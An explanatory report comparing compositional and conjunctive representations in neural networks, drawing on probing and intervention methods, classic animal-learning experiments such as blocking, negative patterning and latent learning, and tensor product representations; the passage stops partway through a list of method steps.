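# Compositional and holistic representation in learned policies and neural networks

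## What is the difference between learning a whole and learning a chain of parts?

A compositional learning system stores what it has learned as codes for the parts of its task and a rule for combining them. A holistic system, in one common sense of the word, stores a separate code for each whole case. Linguists and psychologists have long argued about which better describes people and animals. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, because nobody designs their inner workings and researchers have to examine them after training.

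A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image or a sentence enters as one list, and each layer computes a new list from the one it receives. The network's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input, and a list of them is a vector. Its weights are the multipliers it uses to compute them, which stay the same from one input to the next.

Training sets a network's weights. In training by prediction, the network guesses something already known, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In training by reward, the network selects actions, a program scores the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Neither procedure specifies how the activations should compute the output from the input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*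 (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

A policy is the rule that selects an agent's next action based on what the agent observes and remembers. Here the rule is a trained network, such as one that plays chess or controls a robot arm. A language model is also a policy if each word counts as an action.

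### Three contrasts

Asking whether a policy learned "a whole" or "a chain of parts" combines three separate questions: how the network encodes a single case, whether it represents how parts are arranged, and how far into the future its internal state represents.

A compositional representation encodes a case by combining codes for its parts, using a rule that also applies to new combinations. A conjunctive representation gives a particular combination its own code. Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, study the difference in a game between two networks, in which a sender describes an image in a short string of symbols and a receiver rebuilds the image from the string. They call a language "holistic" if it assigns messages to meanings arbitrarily, without regard to the structure of the meanings. One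 of their image sets varies six attributes, including wall colour, object shape and scale, and has 480,000 combinations. A holistic language for this set needs 480,000 unrelated messages, while a compositional one can build its messages from one symbol for each value of each attribute.

Vision researchers use "holistic" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures from identical sets of sixteen square patches, so that one ordering shows a wolf and another an elephant. A system that only detects which patches are present cannot tell the two pictures apart. For these researchers, holistic processing is sensitivity to how the parts are arranged. A network that encoded "ear patch, top left" would be holistic in this sense but not in that of Elberg and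 colleagues, since it would have analysed the picture into parts and places. The terms *configural sensitivity* (dependence on arrangement) and *conjunctive representation* (the unanalysed code) distinguish the two senses.

The remaining difference is when later actions are specified. An agent might have to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk out. In a stimulus-response chain, seeing the key triggers the grasp, holding the key triggers the unlocking, and the open door triggers the walking. Each action produces the situation that triggers the next, so nothing inside the agent needs to specify the walk before the door is open. A plan representation is an internal state that specifies later actions before they are due and causally influences behaviour. If the agent has one, some of its activations already specify the unlocking and the walk while it is still reaching for the key, and changing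 those activations would change what it does at the door.

These contrasts are independent of each other. An agent can assemble a plan from parts, with codes for "grasp", "unlock" and "walk" that it could reuse in another order for another errand. Or it can have a single undivided code for the whole escape, which specifies all the later actions and shares nothing with the code for getting back in. A chain can likewise use either compositional or conjunctive codes for each situation. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to show that a network plans and that it has reusable parts. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

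### Two colours and two shapes

The difference between compositional and conjunctive codes can be expressed with simple arithmetic on the vectors a network produces for four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Here, *f*(red square) is the vector for the red square, and so on for the others.

An additive code represents an object by adding a vector for its colour to a vector for its shape. Let red be (1, 0), blue (−1, 0), square (0, 1) and circle (0, −1). A conjunctive code might instead have one number for each object, which is 1 when that object is present and 0 otherwise.

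| Object | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

If the code is additive, then turning a circle into a square should change the vector by the same amount whatever the colour. That gives a test:

*f*(red square) − *f*(red circle) − *f*(blue square) + *f*(blue circle) = 0

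For the additive code, the sum is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1, 1 + 1 − 1 − 1) = (0, 0). For the conjunctive code it is (1, −1, −1, 1), which is not zero. Under an additive code, the vectors for any three of the objects also predict the fourth, because *f*(blue circle) must equal *f*(blue square) + *f*(red circle) − *f*(red square). Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, apply this logic on a larger scale. They leave out one combination of attributes, estimate a vector for each attribute from the rest, add up the relevant ones and compare the sum with the vector the model produces. They repeat this with the attribute labels shuffled to show how good a match chance alone would give.

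Such a baseline is essential because no real network returns exactly zero. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measured how much of the variation in image vectors could be explained by adding together one vector for each attribute value. The share was 0.4 to 0.6 across several families of pretrained vision networks, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline and 1 for a perfectly additive code. These networks are therefore partly additive, and the two columns of the table are best read as the ends of a scale.

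A clearly non-zero result shows that the code is not additive in the layer where the researcher measured it, but not that the code is conjunctive. Suppose a network multiplies its codes for colour and shape, with red as 1, blue as 2, square as 1 and circle as 3. The four objects get the codes 1, 3, 2 and 6, and the test gives 1 − 3 − 2 + 6 = 2. The code still has parts and a rule for combining them, and the rule works for new combinations. A network that had met a green square with the code 5 could produce 15 for a green circle it had never seen. The logarithms of these codes would pass the test. Guo and colleagues note more generally that composition may be non-linear, and that the researcher's list of parts may be incomplete or wrong. Sometimes a good code should fail the test, as with "hot dog", whose meaning is not the sum of "hot" and "dog". A non-zero result also does not exclude a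 mixture, in which an additive code sits beside a few numbers reserved for particular combinations and the rest of the network uses only the additive portion.

A score of zero can also mislead, because a network that ignored the objects would give all four the same vector and pass. The test is therefore meaningful only if both colour and shape can be recovered from the code. Even then, a perfect score doesn't show whether the code captures how the elements are arranged. If the network simply adds up the colour and shape vectors of everything in view, a scene with a red square and a blue circle gets the same total as one with a blue square and a red circle. This code is compositional but has no configural sensitivity. A network can fix this by binding each element to its place in a structure, which is called role-filler binding.

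An additive code also limits what the next step can compute. If that step only takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, its responses to the red square and the blue circle must add up to the same total as its responses to the red circle and the blue square. It therefore cannot respond strongly to both objects in the first pair and weakly to both in the second. A conjunctive code allows that pattern of responses, which is one reason psychologists designed animal experiments around such problems.

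### Why good performance does not settle the matter

Watching a memoryless policy shows only how it maps observations to actions. The same observation always yields the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. This is true of a reflex and of a chess program that searches ten moves ahead before acting, so saying that a policy "merely maps situations to responses" doesn't distinguish one memoryless policy from another. A policy with memory is also a map, but its input is the whole history of observations.

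Any such map that covers a finite number of cases can be written as a table. If a planner always gives the same answer to the same position, we can run it once on every position and record the answers. The resulting table reproduces the planner's moves without planning. For noughts and crosses the table is short, with at most 19,683 boards, because each of the nine squares has three possible states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the same game in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They describe a program that could predict each next board perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

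The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block (1981), who imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. It finds the stored conversations that match what the interrogator has typed so far, picks one at random and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but in Block's judgement it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Shieber (2015), in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, argues that no memorising machine could pass such a conversational test.

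For trained networks, the size of the table matters more than the definition of intelligence. Block considered the objection that the table would be too large. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the machine needs about 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that his argument required only logical possibility, which is fair for a claim about concepts. A network, however, is a physical object with a fixed number of weights, so it could plausibly have memorised its training cases but not every case that might come up. Success on the training cases is therefore compatible with a table, a chain or a plan. Telling them apart requires evidence from cases outside the training set or from inside the network.

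### New cases, probes and interventions

The most direct test is to see how a network behaves on new cases. A researcher can train it on three of the four coloured shapes and then present the fourth, the blue circle. An additive code already supplies a vector for the blue circle, but a conjunctive code has no entry for it. Researchers can similarly test for chains by changing the situation halfway through a practised sequence.

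Tests on new cases can miss the reason for a result. A network may succeed because the new case resembles an old one closely enough for the old response to work, or because a heuristic (a local rule that gives a useful answer in some situations without representing the whole problem) happens to cover it. Failure is also ambiguous, since a network may have a good compositional code in one layer and use it poorly in the next. Altering a sequence can be hard to interpret too. An agent that continues as before may be executing a fixed plan, while one that adjusts may be revising a plan or just responding to its current input.

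A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. For example, the researcher might record the activations on many images and fit a weighted sum that separates red objects from blue ones. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations carry information about colour.

Reading out colour with a probe is weak evidence that a code represents colour as a separate part, because the conjunctive code in the table also passes this test. A probe that adds its first two numbers gets 1 for both red objects and 0 for both blue ones. The probe becomes informative about parts only when the researcher withholds a combination. If it is fitted on every object except the blue circle, then with the additive code it can rely on the first number, which classifies the blue circle correctly. With the conjunctive code,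 the number reserved for the blue circle was zero throughout the fitting, so the probe has learned nothing about that number. The probe must also be simple. Uselis and colleagues use only linear readouts because a sufficiently powerful readout could memorise the answers for any code that gives different inputs different vectors, and so make all such codes look compositional.

Li and colleagues describe two more ways that probes can mislead. First, the information may already be easy to read from the input, in which case a successful probe doesn't show that the network computed it. Fitting the same kind of probe to the raw input, or to a network with random weights, provides a comparison. Second, the information may be present but unused, with the later layers drawing on other activations. Probes for plans are especially easy to misinterpret. In a pure stimulus-response chain, an agent that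 holds a key will usually unlock a door next, so a probe can predict the unlocking from activations that only represent the key. For such reasons, Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, which then need a causal test.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations, made to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues describe an example from 2017, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The researchers who trained it found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable. The network generated negative text when they held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

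In the coloured-shapes example, adding (−2, 0) to the additive code for a red square gives the code for a blue square, and the same edit turns a red circle into a blue circle. In the conjunctive code, the edit that turns a red square into a blue one is (−1, 0, 1, 0), but applying it to a red circle gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), which does not represent any coloured shape. The corresponding experiment for a plan is to change the activations that supposedly specify a later action and check whether that action changes while the present one stays the same.

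Interventions can also mislead. A null result may mean only that backup components took over, or that the network holds the same information in several layers and the researcher changed just one. A positive result may arise because the edit pushed the activations into a state that no real input produces. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers disagree over whether one popular technique, which replaces a selected part of the activations with values from another input, can create the illusion of a mechanism. They also cite evidence that scores for how faithfully an explanation matches a network depend on how the researcher intervenes.

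A single network may also use its parts on some inputs and not on others. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still relies on various brittle heuristics to make predictions. They suspect that many networks are like this, so when a probe or an intervention works well but imperfectly, the network may be using its parts only some of the time.

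## Which animal experiments challenged part-based accounts of learning?

Twentieth-century animal psychologists could not read or edit an animal's internal representations, so they tested theories using tasks where a theory made a definite prediction about behaviour. Most of these theories were part-based accounts, which explained behaviour by associations attached to separate stimuli and responses. An anomaly is a finding that a given part-based account does not predict. Each anomaly counts against a particular assumption, which theorists could often replace while keeping the rest of the account.

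The tradition goes back to Edward Thorndike, who proposed in 1898 that a connection forms between a stimulus and a response whenever reward follows the response. According to *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001), later theories such as Clark Hull's (1943) were still based on stimulus-response connections, while theories since 1970 have focused more on connections between stimuli. Researchers study connections between stimuli mainly through Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral signal such as a tone precedes food or a shock until the animal responds to the signal itself.

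### Blocking and the error-correction rule

In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin (1967) tested the simplest view of conditioning, that an animal associates a signal with a shock if the two occur together often. While rats pressed a bar for food, a three-minute noise or light occasionally came on and ended in a brief shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the signal by the total during the signal and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the signal had no effect, and a ratio near zero means the rat almost stopped pressing.

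One group received eight shocks, each preceded by the noise and the light together. When Kamin then presented the light alone, the median ratio was 0.05, so the rats feared it. A second group first had sixteen trials in which the noise alone preceded the shock, then the same eight trials with both. Its median ratio to the light was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 for rats never trained with the light. Earlier learning about the noise had blocked learning about the light. Kamin's companion paper, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, reports a partial block, with a ratio of 0.26, after only four prior noise trials.

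Of 153 rats trained on the noise, 106 showed less suppression when the light was first added than on the trial before, and only 17 showed more. The rats had evidently noticed something, contrary to Kamin's first suspicion that they had missed the light. He proposed instead that an animal learns about a signal only when the event that follows is surprising. Consistent with this, raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when the light was introduced nearly eliminated the block (0.14), whereas a 4-milliamp shock throughout left most of it in place (0.36).

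Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner gave the idea a mathematical form in 1972. In Pearce and Bouton's statement of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, one trial changes the associative strength of a cue A by

Δ*V*(A) = αβ(λ − *V*(total))

Here *V*(A) is the strength of the link from cue A to the outcome, and *V*(total) is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. λ is the strength that the outcome can support, which is zero if the outcome does not occur. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1, and α depends on the cue and β on the outcome. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Earlier rules had subtracted only the cue's own strength from λ, so learning about one cue could not affect learning about another.

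Suppose αβ is 0.5 for both cues and λ is 1. Cue A precedes the outcome three times, and then A and B precede it together.

| Trial | Error at the start | *V*(A) afterwards | *V*(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2: A alone | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3: A alone | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4: A and B | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 5: A and B | 0 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

After three pairings, cue A has a strength of 0.875, which leaves an error of only 0.125 when cue B is added. B gains half of that on the first joint trial and nothing after that. Without the pretraining, the error on that trial would have been 1, and B would have gained 0.5. A stronger shock raises λ, which makes the error positive again, so B gains strength.

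In this example, B gains all its strength on the first joint trial. A smaller learning rate would spread the gain over several trials, with most of it early. Kamin found much the same in his rats. Some had one trial with the noise and light together, followed by seven with the noise alone, while others had all eight trials with both. When he later trained both groups on the light alone, the median ratio over four trials was 0.28 for each group, compared with 0.38 for rats that had never had a joint trial.

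Blocking shows that pairing a cue with an outcome is not enough for learning, but it is not evidence that animals learn about combinations of cues as wholes. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts blocking by giving each cue one number and adding the numbers, so the result supports part-based theory with error correction. The rule may not be the full explanation, however. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals stop attending to cues that predict an outcome less well than the others present, and Pearce and Bouton conclude from the evidence that blocking probably has several causes.

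### When two cues together mean the opposite

Adding up what an animal has learned about each cue fails to explain its behavior in a different task, negative patterning. In this task, food follows a tone or a light presented alone, but not the two together. Animals can learn to respond to either cue alone and to hold back when both appear.

Suppose food follows cue A alone and cue B alone but not the compound AB, so the correct response is 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to AB. If each cue has its own strength and strengths add, then *V*(A) = 1 and *V*(B) = 1, so the compound has a strength of 2. This predicts that the animal will respond most strongly to the compound, when there is no food. The account still fails if strength translates into behaviour differently, as long as more strength never means less responding.

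A constant level of responding, due perhaps to the experimental chamber itself, could make the sums fit the three trial types. A constant of 2 and a strength of −1 for each cue give the required responses of 1 to A, 1 to B and 0 to both together. But they also give 2 when neither cue is present, so the animal would respond most between trials. If the required response to neither cue is 0, the test used earlier for colours and shapes gives *f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) + *f*(neither) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Any additive code would give 0, so none can produce all four responses.

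Wagner and Rescorla repaired their theory by assuming that a compound creates an extra cue, which the animal treats like any other. They called it a configural cue. If this cue, X, has a strength of −2, the response to the compound is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while A and B alone still produce 1. In this report's terms, X is a conjunctive representation because it stands for one particular combination. X is present whenever A and B occur together, however they are arranged, even though psychologists call it "configural".

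Pearce and Bouton point out that the repaired theory is still part-based, because X forms a separate association. The repair could also require many extra cues. Ten cues form 45 pairs and 1,013 compounds of two or more, and a theory that allowed a cue for every compound would have to explain why animals do not just memorise each case.

In 1987 John Pearce proposed the opposite theory, in which the whole pattern of stimulation enters into a single association and responses spread to other patterns according to their similarity. He measured the similarity of two patterns as the square of the number of elements they share, divided by the product of the numbers of elements in each. A and AB share one element, so their similarity is 1²/(1 × 2) = 0.5, while A and B share none, so theirs is 0. The theory can then explain negative patterning without an additional cue. If A and B each have a strength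 of 2 and AB has a strength of −2, the response to A is 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, and the response to AB is −2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. Pearce's theory treats patterns as conjunctive in learning, but its similarity measure still requires the animal to have analysed them into elements.

The two theories make different predictions for a harder task in which food follows A and follows BC, but not ABC. If strengths add, B and C together should produce more responding than A alone, so animals should find ABC easier to tell from BC than from A. Pearce's theory predicts the reverse, because on his measure ABC has a similarity of 2/3 to BC and only 1/3 to A. Redhead and Pearce ran the experiment with pigeons in 1995, and the birds found ABC harder to tell from BC than from A, as Pearce's theory predicts.

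In another experiment that Pearce and Bouton review, Pearce and Wilson (1991) tested how later training affects earlier training that it conflicts with. Rats learned that food followed A but not AB, and then that food followed B. If the rats simply added the strengths of A and B, B's strength would first become negative and then positive, and they would end up responding more to AB than to A. Responding to AB recovered somewhat but stayed below responding to A.

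Tests with new combinations of familiar cues have had mixed results, some favouring Pearce's theory and others favouring the view that the cues' strengths add together. There is also evidence that one cue can control what another signals. Ross and Holland (1981) gave rats food after a light followed by a tone, but not after the tone alone. Rats normally rear up at a light that signals food and jerk their heads at a tone that signals food. In this experiment, the light increased head-jerking during the tone, as if it had activated the association between tone and food. If the light had only added its own strength, the rats should have reared. Other results of this kind suggest that animals often keep the two cues separate within the compound, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats each compound as a single pattern. Pearce and Bouton conclude that animals do acquire associations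 based on entire patterns, but that it's too early to say whether these underlie all associative learning.

### Extinction without erasure

When a signal stops predicting food, the response to it fades, which psychologists call extinction. The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats this as unlearning. With λ at 0 and the same learning rate as before, a strength of 0.875 falls to 0.4375, then about 0.219, then about 0.109. Under the rule, an animal whose strength had dropped to 0.109 would be in the same state as one whose strength had only ever reached 0.109, and rest alone would not raise the strength.

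Ivan Pavlov found that an extinguished response in his dogs partly returned after an interval with no further training. This effect, called spontaneous recovery, counts against the assumption that extinction erases the original association.

Associationists reply by adding a second link. Mark Bouton has argued that extinction leaves the excitatory association in place and adds an inhibitory one that depends more on context. Suppose that the original strength stays at 0.875 and extinction adds an inhibition of −0.875. If a change of context then halves the inhibition, the net strength rises from 0 to 0.4375 without any new learning. This explains recovery after a rest only if the passage of time counts as a change of context.

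Spontaneous recovery is weak evidence about whether animals learn about parts or wholes. Pearce's theory, in which entire patterns enter into associations, also predicts that extinction erases earlier conditioning, so it needs the same amendment as part-based theories.

### Choosing the lighter grey

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, argued that animals respond to relations between stimuli. In work published in 1918, he trained hens to take grain from the lighter of two grey papers. He then paired that paper with an even lighter one. The hens mostly chose the new paper, an effect called transposition. If training had attached a strength only to each particular shade, they should have preferred the familiar paper, which had brought them food.

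Kenneth Spence replied in 1937 that absolute strengths could produce the effect if they spread to similar stimuli. In his account, training makes the rewarded shade attractive and the unrewarded one unattractive, and both tendencies extend to neighbouring shades. The animal then chooses the shade with the higher net value. The invented numbers below illustrate this, with the unrewarded grey at step 3 of a brightness scale and the rewarded grey at step 4.

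| Brightness step | Attraction | Inhibition | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (unrewarded) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 (rewarded) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The hen has learned to prefer step 4 to step 3, and it will also prefer the new step 5 to step 4, although nothing in the hen represents "lighter". Unlike a rule about relations, this account also predicts that the hen should choose the darker paper between steps 6 and 7, so transposition should weaken or reverse as the test pair moves away from the training pair. Experimenters have often found that it weakens with distance.

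Spence's account has more trouble explaining how animals trained to choose the middle-sized of three squares respond to a new set. Inhibition spreads from the unrewarded sizes on both sides, so net value peaks at the rewarded size and the animal should keep choosing that size. Gonzalez, Gentry and Bitterman (1954) found that chimpanzees transposed instead, choosing the middle size of the new set. Transposition to nearby pairs is therefore evidence only against accounts in which learned strengths do not spread to similar sizes, while transfer to distant pairs or to a new middle size is better evidence that an animal represents the relation.

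### Mazes learned without food

Thorndike's principle made reward the cause of learning. In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, and another found none until the seventh day. The day after its first meal in the maze, the second group made far fewer errors. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik used a larger maze, with fourteen choice points, to compare rats that always found food, rats that never did, and rats that first found it on day 11. By day 12 the last group was doing about as well as the rats that had been fed all along.

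If reward strengthens each correct turn a little at a time, one reward should have produced only a small improvement. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to show it, and he called this latent learning. In his view, reward affects performance by making an animal more likely to use what it has already learned (Ormrod, 2008).

However, the experiments did not remove every form of reward. The unfed rats left the maze at the end of each run and ate later in their home cages, and their errors fell somewhat even before there was any food in the maze. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a critical review of 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004, lists as one of their persistent errors the claim that these experiments proved unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. In later versions of Hull's theory, the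 size of the reward affected how vigorously an animal used a habit, separately from the habit's strength, so a sudden improvement no longer had to mean sudden learning. Latent learning also does not show what form the knowledge took. A rat could have stored links from each corridor to the next without any overall layout.

In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman wrote that he thought rats had a cognitive map, a representation of where places lie relative to each other, from which they could work out routes they had never practised. His best-known evidence came from the sunburst maze, which he built with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish in 1946. Rats learned an indirect route to food, then the experimenters blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats with only associations should take path 9 or 10, the nearest to the old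 route, while rats with a map should take something like path 6, which pointed towards the food. More rats chose path 6 than any other path.

Kim reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate the short-cut result, and that most psychologists don't know about these failures. The original maze also had a lamp near the food, so rats that had only learned to approach the light would have headed in the right direction.

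Hull offered a more general account of detours in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), which tried to explain in stimulus-response terms how a rat that prefers a long path comes to prefer a short one. On his account, an animal that has reached the same goal by several routes has a family of habits ranked by strength, and when the strongest fails, the next takes over. Tolman and Honzik had run a harder test in 1930. Their rats knew three paths to food, of which the shortest and the middle one shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats backed out of the shortest path and went straight to the longest. Under a fixed ranking, they would have tried the middle path next. To explain this result with associations alone, Hull's account needs an internal stimulus that links the middle path to the blocked stretch before the rat gets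 there, and that stimulus would serve partly as a map.

Scholars disagree about what Tolman meant by a map. Philosophers and psychologists usually read his 1948 article as the point where he gave up behaviourism and began explaining behaviour in terms of internal representations, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading distorts the article by judging it against later psychology.

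### Working for food that has lost its appeal

In a pure stimulus-response account, reward strengthens the link between a lever and pressing it, but the reward is not part of what the animal learns. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in 1981 with rats that earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind regardless of what they did. While the rats had no access to the lever, the researchers gave some of them an injection that made them ill after they ate the earned pellets, and gave others the injection after they ate the free ones. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing.

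The rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less. Pressing had never brought them a pellet they disliked, so no bad consequence could have weakened the link from lever to pressing. The free-pellet group had been just as ill, which rules out a general effect of sickness. The rats must have learned something about which food pressing produced.

Associationists can explain this result by changing what they take to be associated. If the rat has linked pressing to the pellet, and the pellet now arouses disgust, pressing declines. Theorists were already moving toward this view because experiments in the early 1970s had shown that a Pavlovian signal activates a memory of the particular event it predicts. The older idea of a link between stimulus and response still explains some behavior. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much longer training kept pressing after the pellets had lost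 their value, as though the action had become a habit.

Devaluation is evidence that an animal represents the consequence of an action, but not that it represents a plan in the sense used here, because a single press has no later actions for a plan to specify.

### Lashley's case against chains

Chaining theory treats even long sequences of movements as stimulus-response chains, in which the sensation of each movement triggers the next. Karl Lashley argued against it in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951). According to Terrace's *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* (2010), the core of the argument is that chaining cannot explain knowledge of the relations between nonadjacent items.

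Lashley's main example was language. "Right", "write" and "rite" sound the same but are followed by different words in different sentences, so the sound alone cannot determine the next word. The same problem arises in the sequence A-B-C-D-B-E, where B must trigger C the first time and E the second. No set of associations can do both if each item is triggered only by the one before it. Lashley added that a pianist's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second, or about one every 62 milliseconds, which he thought was too fast for the sensation of one stroke to trigger the next. He also pointed to slips in which a speaker or typist produces an item too early, which suggest that later items are already active before their turn.

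Associationists can respond by enlarging the trigger. Wayne Wickelgren proposed in 1969 that the units of speech are sounds coded together with their neighbours, so that "B after A" and "B after D" are different units with different successors. A chain of these conjunctive codes can produce A-B-C-D-B-E, but it fails whenever the relevant item lies further back than the code reaches. In *Why Private Events Are Associative*, Epstein (2009) defends chaining more broadly, arguing that every response is also a stimulus, even if nobody can observe it, and describing thinking as "covert autochaining". A chain that can include unobserved steps and respond to events long past can produce almost any sequence, but it is hard to distinguish from a plan by watching behaviour. Lashley's argument is decisive against chains in which only the last movement triggers the next.

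### Signatures to look for in a network

Some of these designs need adapting for neural networks. A network with fixed weights does not change over time, so spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart, and researchers have to change the context or retrain the network instead. In other respects networks are better subjects than rats, because researchers can train exact copies of one network under different conditions and look for the internal states that psychologists had to infer.

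| Finding | Assumption at stake | Signature in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Pairing a cue with an outcome is enough for learning | After training on A and then on A with B, the network responds less to B alone than a copy trained only on A with B. A change in the outcome restores learning about B. |
| Negative patterning | The response to a compound is the sum of the responses to its parts | The network responds to A and to B but not to both. Removing an internal code for the combination brings the response to both back. |
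| Spontaneous recovery | Extinction erases the association | The old response returns in a changed context, or the network relearns it faster than a copy that never had it. |
| Transposition | The network has learned only a value for each particular stimulus | The network applies "lighter" to pairs far from the training pair, and "middle-sized" to new sets of three. |
| Latent learning | Learning requires reward | After exploring without reward, the network needs fewer rewarded trials than a copy that did not explore. |
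| Detours | The network has learned only the routes it practised | On the first attempt after a block, the network takes a workable new route and avoids familiar ones that pass through the block. |
| Outcome devaluation | The value of an action does not depend on a representation of its outcome | When separate training lowers the value of an outcome, the network stops choosing the action that leads to it before trying that action again. |
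| Serial order | The last item alone triggers the next | Activations specify a later item before it is due, and changing them alters that item while the current one stays the same. |

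## How can a network's vectors be tested for structure built from parts?

As with the coloured shapes, a plain sum of word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code. To avoid this, a system has to represent which element occupies which position, as well as which elements are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Language models can distinguish such sentences, so they must bind words to positions. The open question is whether they do so by combining a code for the word with a code for the position.

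Adding a vector for each position would not distinguish the sentences because, leaving the verb aside, (cats + subject) + (dogs + object) equals (dogs + subject) + (cats + object). A network could distinguish them by having one vector for "cats as subject", an unrelated one for "cats as object", and so on for every word and position, but each vector would then be a conjunctive representation of a word and its position. Multiplying the word's vector by the position's vector distinguishes the sentences and keeps both vectors reusable.

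### Multiplying fillers by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out this idea in 1990 as the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers (its elements), each paired with a role (the element's position), and gives every filler and every role a vector. The tensor product of a filler *f* and a role *r*, written *f* ⊗ *r*, is a grid with a row for each entry of *f* and a column for each entry of *r*. Each cell holds the product of its row's entry and its column's entry. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the grids for its pairs.

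McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, add a step that stretches, rotates and resizes the grid into a vector of the length a given network uses:

code = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here *W* is a matrix of multipliers and *b* is a fixed vector, and both are the same for every input.

In a small example without the verb, *W* or *b*, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (1, 1). The table gives each grid's entries row by row.

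| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the words | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Subject's grid | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object's grid | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Sum of the two grids | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

To recover a filler, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role we want and 0 with the other. For the subject this is (1, −1), because (1, 0) · (1, −1) = 1 and (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Multiplying each row of the first sum by this vector gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, the vector for cats. The second sum gives (3, 1), the vector for dogs. The vector (0, 1) recovers the objects. This procedure, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

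Unbinding uses only weighted sums, so a linear probe can do it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, calculated probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence directly from a fitted equation of this form. Those probes were about as accurate as probes trained in the usual way.

### Replacing an encoding with an equation

Smolensky proposed the scheme as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, ask whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training. Their method, DISCOVER, goes back to *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), which applied it to recurrent networks, the kind that read their input one item at a time. It has four steps:

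1. Record the trained network's encodings of many inputs, without changing its weights.
2. Choose the fillers and a role scheme, which is a rule that gives each filler its role. In the list Q M Z V, for example, M is second from the left and third from the right.
3. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the recorded encodings.
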